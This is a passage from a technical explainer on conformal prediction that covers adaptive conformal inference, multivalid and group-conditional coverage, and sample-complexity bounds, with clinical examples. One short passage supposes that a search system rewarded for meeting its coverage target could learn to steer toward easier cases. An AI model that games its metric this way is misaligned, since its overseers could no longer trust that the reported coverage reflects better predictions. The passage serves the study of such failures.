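The left side is the accumulated error, which is the number of misses minus the number the target permits. The update lowers any threshold above B, because such a threshold never misses, and raises any threshold below 0, because such a threshold always misses. If the threshold starts between 0 and B, it therefore stays within one step of that range, and the accumulated error is at most (B + η)/η in either direction. With B = 20 mmHg and η = 1, that is 21 misses, so coverage is within 2.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 rounds and within 0.21 after 10,000.

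The original version adjusts the nominal miss rate instead of the threshold, but its proof has the same structure. *CAS* (2026), a paper on search agents, outlines that proof.

Holding the count this close to the target makes the threshold less accurate when the data are stable. Even with the correct threshold, the number of misses would vary by chance. Over 10,000 rounds with a 90% target, its standard deviation would be √(0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000) = 30. ACI always keeps the count within 21 of the target, which it can do only by moving away from the correct threshold to offset earlier chance variation. Gui and colleagues prove that a long-run guarantee need not slow the rate at which a method learns from stable data if the permitted error grows at least as fast as √T. Tighter guarantees always slow it. Their method reaches the best possible rate by running split conformal prediction and intervening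 only when the count is about to leave its permitted range.

### Meeting the target without better predictions

A method can meet a long-run target of 90% coverage by returning every possible answer 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. This method is useless, and multivalid coverage rules it out. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, found that ACI does something similar on a hard enough sequence. On stock-market data sorted by increasing score, ACI met its target by returning the widest possible interval most of the time and occasionally a short one that missed.

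Another trick is to change the mix of cases. Suppose a clinic's system misses the true answer in 2% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, and also advises the clinic on which referrals to accept.

| | Share of hard situations | Misses from easy situations | Misses from hard situations | Total miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 0.70 × 2% = 1.4% | 0.30 × 40% = 12.0% | 13.4% |
| After | 20% | 0.80 × 2% = 1.6% | 0.20 × 40% = 8.0% | 9.6% |

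Coverage counts only the rounds played, so by declining hard patients the clinic goes from failing its 90% target to meeting it without improving any prediction. If 300 of 1,000 referrals are hard, declining 125 of those 300 is enough.

ACI gives no protection against this kind of steering. At a miss rate of 13.4%, it would have raised the threshold and given patients larger prediction sets. Once the clinic declines enough hard referrals, the miss rate falls and ACI no longer makes that correction. The clinic may have good reasons to send hard cases to a specialist hospital, but nobody can tell from the overall miss rate whether the predictions got better or the cases got easier.

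A system may also steer the sequence without anyone intending it. *CAS* applies ACI to a search system whose policy keeps changing, which shifts the data. If training rewarded such a system for meeting its coverage target, it could learn to take on easier cases.

A developer can expose steering by adding "hard situations" to the group family. The miss rate in that group is 40% in both rows of the table, so the system fails to meet the group's target regardless of the mix of easy and hard situations. If coverage is at least 90% in both the easy and the hard group, overall coverage is at least 90% for any mix, for the same reason as with separate calibration on disjoint groups.

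The guarantee for hard situations is much weaker if the system steers away from them so that they rarely occur. Suppose the system runs ACI separately on these situations, which keeps their accumulated error to at most 21. Over 3,000 hard rounds, coverage is within 0.7 percentage points of the target. Over 30 hard rounds, the bound is 70 points, so coverage could be as low as 20%. The people who remain in the group may also be the mildest of the hard cases, in which case their results are weak evidence about the patients whom the clinic declined.

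### When the system must know who belongs to an event

The developer declares the family of events before the first round, and the adversary controls only the sequence. In each round the adversary fixes the input and the distribution of the answer, the system sets its threshold, and the answer appears. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) allows a round's membership in an event to depend on the input, the threshold and everything that happened in earlier rounds. The only requirement is that the system can determine membership when it makes the prediction.

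No useful method can protect an event that somebody picks after seeing the answers. Let M be the set of rounds that the system missed. Coverage on M is

(hits in M) ÷ (rounds in M) = 0,

because M contains no hits by definition. This is true of every method that misses at least once. A method that never misses against an adversary with a free choice of answers must return every possible answer in every round.

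Setting a minimum size for events doesn't solve the problem. If 100 of 1,000 rounds are misses, somebody can pick those 100 and any 100 hits. The resulting event contains a fifth of all rounds and has 50% coverage.

"The rounds right after a miss" is a valid event, since the system knows before each round whether it missed the previous one. An auditor can also study past misses and propose a new event, with protection starting in the next round.

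Despite the proof, a guarantee is possible for some events that involve the answer. Suppose a system keeps a separate threshold for each label, as in the earlier example with handwritten digits, and after each round applies the ACI update only to the true label's threshold. The accumulated error for each label is then bounded, even though the true label is not available at prediction time. This works because the developer declared the labels beforehand and the system compares each candidate label with that label's threshold. The methods in the rest of this section use one threshold for all candidate answers in a round, so they require event membership to be available at prediction time.

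### Multivalid prediction

Bastani and colleagues aim for the target coverage in every pair of a group and a threshold level, even when groups overlap and an adversary controls the sequence. Their algorithm, MVP ("multivalid prediction"), divides the range of thresholds into m levels and works as follows.

1. For every pair of a group and a level, the system keeps a running total of how far coverage has been above or below the target.
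2. When a new case arrives, it combines the totals of that case's groups into one number for each level. The number is positive if the level has tended to cover too often in those groups and negative if it has covered too rarely.
3. If all the numbers are positive, the system sets the lowest threshold. If all are negative, it sets the highest.
4. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring levels whose numbers have opposite signs. It chooses at random between a threshold just below their common border and a threshold on the border, with probabilities that make the two numbers cancel.

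For example, suppose that for an older woman the level from 14 to 16 mmHg has the number +2 and the level from 16 to 18 has −1. The system sets a threshold just below 16 with probability 1/3 and exactly 16 with probability 2/3. These thresholds give nearly identical prediction sets, so an answer that is a hit for one is almost certainly a hit for the other. A hit increases the lower level's surplus and reduces the upper level's deficit, and a miss does the reverse. On average the two effects cancel (1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0), so the adversary gains nothing by choosing a hit over a miss.

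The argument requires that scores rarely fall in the tiny gap between the two thresholds. Bastani and colleagues note that a developer can ensure this by adding a little random noise to the scores.

For a pair with n rounds, the expected gap between actual and target coverage shrinks roughly as 1/√n, even if those rounds are a small part of the sequence. This rate is close to the best possible, because coverage would fluctuate by about that much through chance alone. But the constants in the bound are large. With 20 groups and ten levels, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points even for a pair with 10,000 rounds. Bastani and colleagues believe that a better analysis would improve the dependence on the number of groups and levels, but for now the evidence that the method works in practice comes from experiments.

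One experiment compared MVP with ACI on predicting the volatility of stock returns over 20 years, with a 90% coverage target. The 20 overlapping groups consisted of every trading day, every second day, every third day and so on up to every twentieth. Days in more groups received more added noise. MVP came close to the target in every group. ACI fell short in most of them, by as much as 10 to 20 percentage points, and offset this by covering too often on days that belonged only to the group of all days. On the original data, with no added noise and only overall coverage measured, the two methods did about equally well.

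In another experiment, MVP started on Californian census data, which was then switched to data from Pennsylvania with no signal of the change. MVP reached the correct coverage with smaller intervals than split conformal prediction calibrated on the Californian data.

### Adaptive conformal inference for several groups

Ramalingam and colleagues extend ACI to overlapping groups by keeping one number, θ_g, for each group. The threshold for a case is the sum of the numbers for all the groups it belongs to. When the answer appears, the system updates each of those numbers by the ACI rule:

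θ_g ← θ_g + η(e_t − α) for every group g that contains the case.

The method is called group-conditional ACI (GCACI). If the developer includes "everyone" as a group, every case belongs to at least one group, and the guarantee also applies to overall coverage.

All the numbers start at zero, so θ_g/η always equals the accumulated error in group g. With a single group, θ_g is the threshold and can't leave the range of the scores by more than one step. With overlapping groups, only the sums have to stay near that range. The number for women could rise while the number for over-65s fell by the same amount, which would leave the threshold for older women unchanged. Women could then accumulate more and more excess misses.

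To bound this drift, Ramalingam and colleagues track the sum of the squares of all the θ_g. Because scores are between 0 and 1, a threshold that misses must be below 1, and a threshold that hits cannot be negative. With k groups, the sum therefore grows by at most η²(1 − α)²k + 2η(1 − α) after a miss and by at most η²α²k after a hit. Over T rounds the sum grows at most in proportion to T, so no θ_g can grow faster than √T.

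With a 90% target, 20 groups and η = 1, the accumulated error in any group is at most √(18T) after T rounds, or about 424 misses after 10,000 rounds. This bound allows a coverage gap of up to 21 percentage points in a group with 2,000 of those rounds, and it guarantees nothing for a group with fewer than 424.

In the experiments, coverage was far better than this bound. Ramalingam and colleagues compared GCACI with MVP on three sequences with a 90% target.

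| Data | Rounds | Groups | Change during the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of AMD shares, 2000 to 2020 | 5,283 days | 20, by position in the sequence | Market conditions, plus added noise |
| Noise from aircraft wing sections | Part of a dataset of 1,503 cases | 6, by position in the sequence | Artificial shift in the inputs |
| Income in census records | 52,794 people | 12: nine codes for race, two sexes and everyone | California first, then Pennsylvania |

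GCACI approached the target much faster than MVP on all three. On the census data it did so even in four very small racial groups that Bastani and colleagues had left out of their experiments. MVP had not fully converged for some of the smaller groups there by the end. The comparison is a little unfair to MVP because MVP also balances coverage at each threshold level, while GCACI's guarantee holds only for groups whose membership does not depend on the threshold.

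The largest θ_g stayed below a small constant throughout each experiment. Based on this evidence, Ramalingam and colleagues conjecture that the accumulated error grows much more slowly than √T when every case is either fully in a group or fully outside it. They suggest it might even have a limit that depends only on the number of groups. They could not prove this. The conjecture would be false for fractional membership, because θ_g grows in proportion to √T in a sequence they construct with a single group whose weights shrink over time.

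### A version without a step size

GCACI requires the developer to choose η in advance, and a value that suits a calm period may make the method adapt too slowly when conditions change. Bharti and colleagues remove this choice with a method called POGO, which treats each group as a betting game.

Each group starts with an imaginary wealth of 1/k. In every round that includes the group, the system bets a fraction β of the group's wealth on the next outcome, with a positive β for a miss and a negative β for a hit. The group's contribution to the threshold, θ_g, is β times its wealth. When everyone is either in or out of a group, the fraction has a simple formula:

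β = (λ − α) / (α(1 − α)), where λ = (misses in the group so far + ½) / (rounds in the group so far + 1).

Suppose the target is 90% and a group has had 14 misses in 99 rounds. Then λ = 14.5/100 = 0.145 and β = 0.045/0.09 = 0.5, so the group adds half its wealth to the threshold. Its wealth grows by 45% if the next round is a miss and shrinks by 5% if it is a hit. A run of misses therefore raises the threshold faster and faster, with no step size to set.

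In the proof, if one group's accumulated error became large, betting that the error would continue in the same direction would have made that group's wealth grow exponentially. But Bharti and colleagues show that the total wealth of all groups can't exceed 1 plus (1 − α) times the sum of the scores. When scores have an upper limit, this bound grows at most in proportion to T. The accumulated error in a group with T_g rounds must therefore stay below roughly √(T_g · ln(kT)).

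This bound depends on the size of the group instead of the length of the whole sequence, so it is much tighter for small groups. The next table gives the largest coverage gap that each theorem allows after 10,000 rounds with 20 groups, a 90% target, scores between 0 and 1, and η = 1 for GCACI.

| Rounds in the group | GCACI | POGO |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 2,000 | 21 points | 4.8 points |
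| 100 | No guarantee | 35 points |

POGO's advantage in experiments is smaller. In simulations with 50 groups and 50,000 rounds, it gave the shortest intervals at each level of coverage. After an abrupt change in one group, it avoided the long runs of misses seen in some versions of GCACI with small step sizes. Bharti and colleagues also tested POGO on forecasting share prices and on predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, with patients grouped by race, sex and insurance status. In those tests POGO's intervals were slightly shorter, but coverage fell 1 to 2 percentage points below the target.

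POGO does not settle the conjecture about GCACI because it is a different algorithm, and its bound on accumulated error still grows slightly faster than √T for a group that makes up a fixed share of the rounds. *Normalization is Enough* (Lyu and Cheung, 2026) comes closer. It divides the threshold by the number of groups the case belongs to. According to Bharti and colleagues, the accumulated error of this modified method has a bound that does not depend on T, as conjectured for GCACI itself. But this bound doubles with every added group, so with 25 groups it improves on GCACI's bound only after about 45 trillion rounds.

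### Why low regret does not ensure coverage

ACI is a form of online gradient descent, a standard algorithm that guarantees low regret. For thresholds, low regret means that the total pinball loss is not much larger than that of the best single threshold in hindsight. Many algorithms achieve low regret, but Ramalingam and colleagues show that it does not imply good coverage.

They give an example with a 50% target, where the pinball loss is half the distance between threshold and score.

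| | Odd rounds | Even rounds | Average loss | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.5 | 1.0 | | |
| System's threshold | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Best single threshold, such as 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 50% |

The system does better than any single threshold but misses every time, because its thresholds follow the scores closely but are always slightly too low. The same failure can happen without an adversary. Suppose the odd and even rounds are replaced by two kinds of patient who arrive at random, and the system can see which kind has arrived. Any method with group-specific thresholds uses this information, so low regret within each group does not guarantee coverage in that group.

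Swap regret is a stricter standard. For each threshold the system used, it compares the loss in the rounds with that threshold to the loss the best replacement would have given in those rounds. In the example, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 would have reduced the loss in the odd rounds from 0.05 to zero, so the system has high swap regret.

Low swap regret leads to coverage because the pinball loss on any set of rounds is lowest at the threshold that covers a share 1 − α of them. If the system used a threshold of 16 in many rounds and no other threshold would have had much lower loss on them, 16 must be close to the threshold with the right coverage. Group-conditional swap regret applies the same comparison within each pair of a group and a threshold value. When it is low, coverage is close to the target in every pair that comes up often enough, which is multivalid coverage. Ramalingam and colleagues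 also prove the converse, so the two goals are essentially equivalent.

Both directions require that scores don't bunch together. If every score in a pair were exactly 16, a threshold of 16 would have no regret and 100% coverage, while any lower threshold would have no coverage.

ACI's coverage guarantee holds because its threshold stays bounded, not because its regret is low. The best step size for coverage can even be a bad one for regret. GCACI generally reached its coverage target fastest with a step size of 1, but the regret guarantee is strongest at 1/√T and is uninformative when the step size is constant.

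### Events that depend on the prediction or the action

An event is prediction-dependent when the system's own output determines which rounds belong to it. Such events can be defined by, for example, the value of the threshold, the size of the prediction set, or the action that follows from the set. Ramalingam and colleagues credit Noarov and colleagues (2023) with online algorithms that can guarantee coverage on all these kinds of event.

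Suppose a clinic sends patients home if the prediction set contains no serious diagnosis and orders further tests for the rest. Of 1,000 patients, it sends 200 home with 70% coverage and tests 800 with 95% coverage. Overall coverage is

0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.14 + 0.76 = 0.90,

which is exactly on target. But 60 of the 100 misses are among the patients the clinic sent home. This pattern is plausible, because whenever a prediction set contains only minor diagnoses and the patient has a serious one, the patient goes home. Age and sex may not reveal the problem, since the patients at risk are the ones about whom the system was wrongly reassuring.

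The event "sent home" satisfies the rule on membership even though it depends on the prediction. Each threshold determines a prediction set, and each set determines an action, so before the answer appears, the system can work out which events each threshold would cause and take them into account when choosing one.

An action is worth adding to the family if a miss does more harm after it than after other actions, as when a patient goes home untreated. The size of the prediction set is worth adding if staff treat a set with one diagnosis as certain. If the action depends only on the input, for example because the clinic admits everyone over 80, an ordinary group gives the same protection more simply. Most events for exact combinations of diagnoses would be too rare for a meaningful guarantee, and lower bounds for online multicalibration limit how much a better algorithm could help.

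If a doctor examines the patient before deciding what to do, the system cannot know the action when it makes its prediction, so these algorithms cannot guarantee coverage for that action. The clinic can still audit coverage among the patients whom the doctor sent home. The algorithms also require the clinic to learn the true diagnosis after every action. If patients who go home never report back, the clinic cannot count the misses among them.

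The system also influences how often each action occurs. It could send almost nobody home to avoid misses among patients who go home, and a coverage guarantee for the event that a patient is sent home would not measure the unnecessary tests.

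## What a richer family costs in data, set size and time

A clinic that adds "sent home" or "chronic illness" to its group family needs more calibration data, larger prediction sets or more computing time. How much more depends on what the promised 90% refers to, because papers use the same figure for three different guarantees.

The usual conformal guarantee applies to coverage averaged over calibration sets. Suppose half of all possible calibration sets would give the over-65s 85% coverage and the other half 95%. The average is 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds. But the clinic has only one calibration set, so its over-65s get either 85% or 95%. Calibration-conditional coverage is the coverage that this one set yields. The third guarantee is multivalid coverage, which must also hold at each value of the threshold.

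A richer family costs least under the averaged guarantee and most under the multivalid one.

### Coverage averaged over calibration sets

The randomized method of Gibbs and colleagues achieves the target coverage exactly for any finite family and any sample size, so adding groups does not move averaged coverage away from the target. Without randomization, coverage can exceed the target by up to |G| / ((n + 1) · P(G)). The table shows this limit for a group that contains 5% of patients, in a family of ten groups.

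| Calibration cases | Expected cases in the group | Largest possible excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 points |
| 2,000 | 100 | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | 2 points |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 points |

With a 90% target, the first two rows are no limit at all, because coverage can't go above 100%.

The limit on excess coverage grows with the number of groups because a threshold function with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten calibration scores. Cases on the threshold count as covered, and in the worst case all ten belong to the same small group. Separate calibration puts only one score per group on the threshold, so coverage for a group with 500 calibration cases exceeds the target by at most 0.2 percentage points. Randomization removes the excess by including borderline answers only some of the time, but two patients with identical charts can then get different prediction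 sets.

Gibbs and colleagues tested both versions in the simulation where ordinary quantile regression fell short of its target. Each feature defined one group, the cases where that feature was positive, so the groups overlapped heavily. They drew 100 calibration sets at each sample size and measured the overall miss rate. The randomized version averaged the target rate of 10% at every sample size, and the unrandomized version missed less often.

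### How extra groups change the size of prediction sets

Adding groups can widen the prediction sets even when coverage is exact. The effect is easiest to see when the groups are unrelated to the errors. Suppose a model's errors follow the same exponential distribution for every patient, with a mean of 5 mmHg. The ideal 90% threshold is then 5 × ln 10 ≈ 11.5 mmHg for everyone. Suppose also that a clinic divides about 1,000 calibration cases into equal-sized groups of this kind and calibrates each group separately.

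| Groups | Cases per group | Average threshold | Increase over the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 11.54 mmHg | 0.2% |
| 10 | 99 | 11.74 mmHg | 2% |
| 20 | 49 | 11.98 mmHg | 4% |
| 50 | 19 | 12.74 mmHg | 11% |
| 100 | 9 | 14.14 mmHg | 23% |
| 125 | 8 | Infinite | – |

Averaged coverage is exactly 90% in every row except the last, where it is 100%. The sets still grow because large errors are widely spaced, so a threshold that is too high by chance adds more length than an equally unlikely low one removes. The thresholds also differ between groups by chance alone. With nine cases per group, their standard deviation is about 6 mmHg, so patients who are equally easy to predict can get very different intervals.

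Relevant groups can instead make intervals shorter. In the earlier example with age and sex, a single threshold for everyone had to be 16 mmHg. Thresholds of 9 for younger patients and 18 for older ones average 13.5, so calibrating by age makes the average interval 16% shorter. In the survey of medical services, however, calibrating separately by race left the average length almost unchanged.

A developer who doesn't know which groups are relevant can't be sure whether adding an attribute will help or hurt. The table suggests that a useless attribute does little harm when every group has a hundred or more cases, at least for disjoint groups and errors like these. Below about 20 cases per group, the harm is noticeable.

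### Coverage from the calibration set in hand

If a group has n_g calibration cases of its own, its coverage varies around the target from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/n_g). The figures below are for a 90% target.

| Calibration cases in the group | Standard deviation of its coverage |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points |
| 250 | 1.9 points |
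| 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points |

A deviation of one percentage point requires 900 cases from the group. If a clinic sees 1,000 patients a month and 5% of them belong to the group, collecting them takes a year and a half, and the earliest may be out of date by the end.

With many groups, some will have coverage below the target by chance. If a clinic calibrates 20 disjoint groups separately with about 50 cases each, true coverage in the worst group will typically be about 81%. With 1,000 cases each, it will be about 88%. These shortfalls are real and last until the clinic recalibrates, unlike the misleading test results that an auditor can get by chance.

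Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, points out that nobody could do much better, since even measuring a system's coverage on n fresh cases involves an error of this size. The paper also sharpens an older bound by Vovk. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, Vovk's bound allows a shortfall of 3.9 percentage points at any target, while Duchi's allows 2.8 points at a 90% target and 1.3 points at a 99% target. The improvement matters most for high targets, because at 99% a shortfall of 3.9 points would mean almost five times the promised miss rate.

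### Fitting many groups at once

When groups overlap, the developer usually fits one threshold function with d adjustable numbers, and random error in all of them affects coverage. Duchi repeated the simulation of Gibbs and colleagues with 1,000 trials and found that uncorrected quantile regression covers too little, especially with fewer than about ten calibration cases per adjustable number. A formula from Bai and colleagues, which Duchi cites, predicts the shortfall when the inputs are Gaussian. Overall coverage is roughly

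(1 − α) − (d/n) · (½ − α).

At a 90% target, this comes to 88% with 20 cases per adjustable number, 86% with ten and 82% with five.

Duchi used the formula to choose a stricter target for the fit. With ten cases per adjustable number, the developer fits the threshold for 94.4% coverage to get 90%. This correction worked well in the simulation, while a cruder one that sets the target at 99% in the same situation was somewhat too cautious. Neither is proven to give exact coverage. With five cases per adjustable number, the formula gives a target of 100%, so the target cannot go any higher.

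These corrections address the average over all patients. For individual groups, Duchi proves two bounds that hold for the calibration set in hand and for all the groups at once. The simpler one covers d disjoint groups and allows coverage in group G to fall short of the target by

(4 / P(G)) · (√((d/n) · ln(n/d)) + t),

where a larger t makes the bound more certain to hold. With ten groups, a group share of 5% and a million calibration cases, this permits a shortfall of more than 85 points. The bound is correct but useless at any sample size a hospital could reach.

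The sharper bound also covers overlapping groups. It limits the excess miss rate to a constant c times

√( (α / P(G)) · (d ln n + t)/n ) + (d ln n + t)/(P(G) · n).

In the same example, with 95% confidence, this comes to 2 points times c, or 34 points times c with 10,000 cases. The main improvements are that the leading term depends on the square root of the group's share, so the bound loosens less for small groups, and that a low permitted miss rate now tightens the bound. Duchi does not give a value for c, so a developer can use the result to see how error shrinks with more data but not to calculate a sample size.

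Bairaktari and colleagues prove an error bound of order √(d/n) for their version of quantile regression. The error shrinks like 1/√n_G, where n_G is the average number of cases per group. The earlier analysis by Jung and colleagues gave n_G^(−1/4). The improvement comes from a new proof and did not require changing the method. To halve the error, a developer needs four times the data under the new bound and 16 times under the old one.

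They also analyse a version that refits the threshold for every new case. Its averaged coverage error is of order 1/n_G. Ignoring constants, that is 0.25 points with 400 cases per group, compared with 5 points for the particular calibration set being used. This doesn't mean that refitting gives any particular hospital better coverage. Duchi notes, citing Bian and Barber, that methods that refit in this way can't guarantee calibration-conditional coverage without further assumptions.

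### Why no method can avoid the square root

A lower bound shows how far better methods could reduce these errors. Duchi and Bairaktari and colleagues both credit it to Areces and colleagues (2024). It applies to methods that accept an answer when its score is below a fitted threshold or between two fitted thresholds. For any class of weights that take the values +1 and −1 and have complexity d, there is a distribution of data on which the weighted coverage error is at least of order

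√(d · α(1 − α)/n)

with constant probability.

The case of d disjoint groups of equal size shows where the formula comes from. Each group has n/d calibration cases, so its coverage is off by about √(α(1 − α) · d/n), too high in some groups and too low in others. These errors largely cancel in overall coverage. But the class includes a weight that is +1 on the over-covered groups and −1 on the under-covered ones, whichever groups those are. With that weight the errors all have the same sign, so their average is about as large as the error in a typical group.

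At a 90% target, keeping this quantity at one percentage point takes 900 cases per unit of complexity, ignoring constant factors. Ten disjoint groups would need 9,000 cases and a hundred would need 90,000. With a tolerance of five points, each group would need only 36. The number of groups a clinic has enough data for therefore depends heavily on the error it will accept, which a promise of "90% in every group" does not specify.

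### How rich a family can be

VC dimension is a more useful measure of a very large family's richness than the number of groups. A family shatters a set of points if, for every subset of those points, some group contains all the points in the subset and none of the others in the set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters.

The family of all age intervals is infinite, but its VC dimension is only 2. It shatters two patients aged 30 and 50, because there are intervals that contain just the 30-year-old, just the 50-year-old, both, or neither. It cannot shatter any three patients, because an interval that contains the youngest and the oldest also contains the one in between.

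Shattering m points takes at least 2ᵐ groups. The 194 billion decision trees of depth 3 from the earlier example therefore have a VC dimension of at most 37, because shattering 38 points would take 2³⁸, or about 275 billion. Another common family divides patients by whether a weighted sum of their p features exceeds some value, and its VC dimension is p + 1. The family of all balls in p dimensions, which represent "patients similar to this one", has the same VC dimension.

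Barber and colleagues prove that a family can be so rich that restricting the guarantee to it gains nothing. If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the size of the whole dataset, prediction sets must be as long as if the guarantee covered all groups above the minimum size. Such a family can pick out any subset of a pool of patients more than twice as large as the dataset. Groups defined by weighted sums of features reach this point when there are at least 2n + 1 features. In a genetic study with 500 patients and 1,001 measurements on each, a guarantee for every group of this kind would therefore not be useful.

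The theorem assumes that the family shatters almost every set of 2n + 2 points, not just one, and that coverage holds for all exchangeable data. Weighted sums and balls meet the first condition. For independent draws from a fixed population, Barber and colleagues can prove the same result only when the dimension is far above n², so a richer family might work on an ordinary dataset.

They also prove a positive result for families with a VC dimension well below δn/ln²n, where δ is the minimum group size. Their method, which gives each person the largest threshold among their groups, then sets nearly the same thresholds as it would with full knowledge of the population. The remaining error is equivalent to moving the coverage target by an amount of order

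√( VC dimension · ln²n / (δn) ).

For weighted sums of nine features and groups of at least 10%, this is 92 points at n = 10,000. Reducing it to five points takes around 10 million cases, again before constants. The comparison is also with an idealized version of the same cautious rule, so the result does not remove the over-coverage that the rule can cause. Neither theorem gives a result for the wide range of families that fall between the two.

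For classes of functions with graded values instead of yes-or-no groups, a related measure called the fat-shattering dimension plays a similar role. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, study predictors of probabilities that must pass every test in a chosen class. When the predictor is unrestricted, the fat-shattering dimension of that class determines how much data is needed. They see an advantage in choosing a narrow class. For example, a self-driving car with too little training data to detect obstructions at a very low overall error rate may still have enough to pass tests that concentrate on large obstructions, such as parked vehicles. Mistakes about leaves on the road matter much less. The same reasoning supports choosing a short list of groups for which a miss would be especially harmful.

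### Coverage at every threshold level

A common measure of error in multivalid coverage is the multicalibration error ε, the largest error of any group in the family. A group's error is a sum over threshold levels. Each level contributes the gap between the target and the coverage of the group's cases at that level, multiplied by those cases' share of the whole population.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines, up to logarithmic factors, how many cases are necessary and sufficient for a given ε. The number is of order ε⁻² when the number of groups is fixed, and ε⁻³ when it may grow as ε shrinks. The main result is about predicted probabilities, but the same rate holds for quantiles when the outcome's density is bounded. A conformal threshold is a quantile of the score, so the rate also applies to conformal thresholds when the score's density is bounded.

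The rate of ε⁻³ comes from balancing two errors. If the system rounds its predictions for n cases to K levels, rounding causes an error of up to about 1/K. Each level has n/K cases on average, so chance adds an error of about √(K/n). With 20 levels and 8,000 cases, there are 400 cases per level and both errors are about 0.05. More levels would reduce the rounding error but leave fewer cases in each.

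The lower bound shows that no cleverer method can avoid this, even one that randomizes its predictions. For probabilities, the argument has four steps.

1. Divide the inputs into m ordered cells, with m roughly 1/ε. The true probability rises from cell to cell like a staircase, and small variations in the steps encode a hidden message. The number of possible messages grows exponentially with m, and any two staircases differ by about 1/m on average.
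2. Choose a small family of groups whose combinations can approximate every set of the form "all cells up to this one". Because the staircase only rises, the cells where a given prediction is too high always form such a set. Errors in opposite directions then can't hide each other, and a predictor with low multicalibration error must be close to the true staircase.
3. A predictor whose average error is well below 1/m is close to only one of the possible staircases, so it reveals the message.
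4. The message contains about m bits of information. The staircases are so similar that each case supplies only about 1/m² bits. Reading the message therefore takes about m × m² = m³ cases.

For ε = 0.05, m is about 20, and 20 bits at 400 cases per bit again require 8,000 cases. The number of groups in this argument grows only like a power of the logarithm of 1/ε, so the family need not be enormous for the higher data requirement to apply.

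The contrast between 8,000 cases and 400 overstates the benefit of having few groups. For a fixed number of overlapping groups, the simple method estimates each pattern of memberships separately, which takes about 2^|G| · ε⁻² cases. With ten groups and ε = 0.05, that is 409,600. The number of cases needed by the method with the ε⁻³ rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. At ε = 0.05, this method needs fewer cases than the simple one from about five overlapping groups onwards, if the constants are similar.

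Earlier analyses gave much larger data requirements. After conversion to the same error measure, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues requires about ε⁻⁷ cases, or 1.28 billion at ε = 0.05, and methods from 2022 require ε⁻⁴, or 160,000.

Small groups still require a lot of data. A 2-point gap throughout a group with 5% of patients contributes only 0.001 to this measure. Ruling it out requires an ε of 0.001, which makes ε⁻³ a billion cases. That figure applies to the hardest possible data. Ordinary data can require far fewer cases, since Jung and colleagues kept coverage within about one point of the target in their synthetic experiment.

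### Predicting how bad a miss would be

A hospital may want to know how often a prediction set misses and how large the error tends to be when it does. Conditional value at risk measures this kind of severity by averaging the outcomes beyond a quantile. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (August 2026), Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues study such linked predictions, where each quantity is meaningful only relative to the previous ones.

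An example shows why variance predictions need to be linked to predictions of the mean. Suppose one kind of patient always has the outcome 1 and another, equally common kind always has the outcome 2. The variance is zero within each kind, so a perfect predictor of variance gives zero to everyone. But the outcomes of all the people who receive that prediction have a variance of ¼. No predictor of variance alone can be right for each kind of patient and for everyone together. Predicting the mean as well separates the two kinds and removes the conflict.

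For k linked quantities, with k at least 2, the necessary number of cases is of order ε^−(k+2), up to logarithmic factors.

| Error ε | Probability or quantile, fixed number of groups | Probability or quantile, growing family | Quantile with conditional value at risk | Mean, variance and skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 | 160,000 | 3.2 million |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 6.25 million | 312.5 million |
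| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million | 10 billion |

The entries leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful mainly for comparison with each other. Each extra quantity multiplies the data needed by 1/ε because it adds a dimension to the grid of predictions, and each cell of the grid needs its own data.

Adding groups requires few extra cases by comparison. The method of Lu and colleagues uses on the order of ε^−(k+2) + ε⁻² · ln|G| cases, so the number of groups affects only the smaller term. At ε = 0.05, a thousand groups add about 2,800 cases to the 160,000 needed for a quantile with conditional value at risk, and a million groups add about 5,500. A hospital with enough cases for this guarantee can therefore include many groups, although finding the groups where it fails may take a lot of computing.

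### Rates when cases arrive in sequence

In the online setting, a richer family of groups can increase the error that accumulates over T rounds. Within each group, multicalibration error adds up the accumulated gaps between predictions and outcomes at each predicted value. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that this error must be at least of order T^(2/3) with as few as three disjoint groups, if group membership may depend on the system's prediction. Existing algorithms match this rate up to logarithmic factors. A slightly lower rate is possible without groups, so adding these three makes the task strictly harder.

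In the proof, each outcome is 0 or 1. The system is given the true probability of a 1 in each round, and the three groups are the rounds where its prediction is clearly too high, clearly too low, or about right. If the true probability cycles through 100 values over a million rounds, each value comes up 10,000 times.

Even if a system predicts the true probability in every round, the number of 1s at each value will differ by chance from its expectation by a few dozen. The error measure adds the sizes of these differences over the 100 values, so they don't cancel, and the total is several thousand, which is on the order of T^(2/3). If the system shifts a prediction by 0.01 or more to offset past chance errors, that round falls into the "too high" or "too low" group, where all the errors have the same sign. Doing this in most rounds also produces a total of several thousand.

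If membership depends only on the input, a fixed number of groups does not change the rate, because the system can run a separate copy of the best algorithm for each pattern of memberships. When the number of groups grows like (log T)^3, the rate is again T^(2/3).

These lower bounds apply to multicalibration of predicted probabilities, not to plain group coverage, which counts hits and misses within each group without separating them by prediction. Group-conditional methods for plain coverage have accumulated errors of order √T, or roughly √T_g for a group with T_g rounds. For a group that appears in 1,000 of 100,000 rounds, √T is about 316 and √T_g is about 32.

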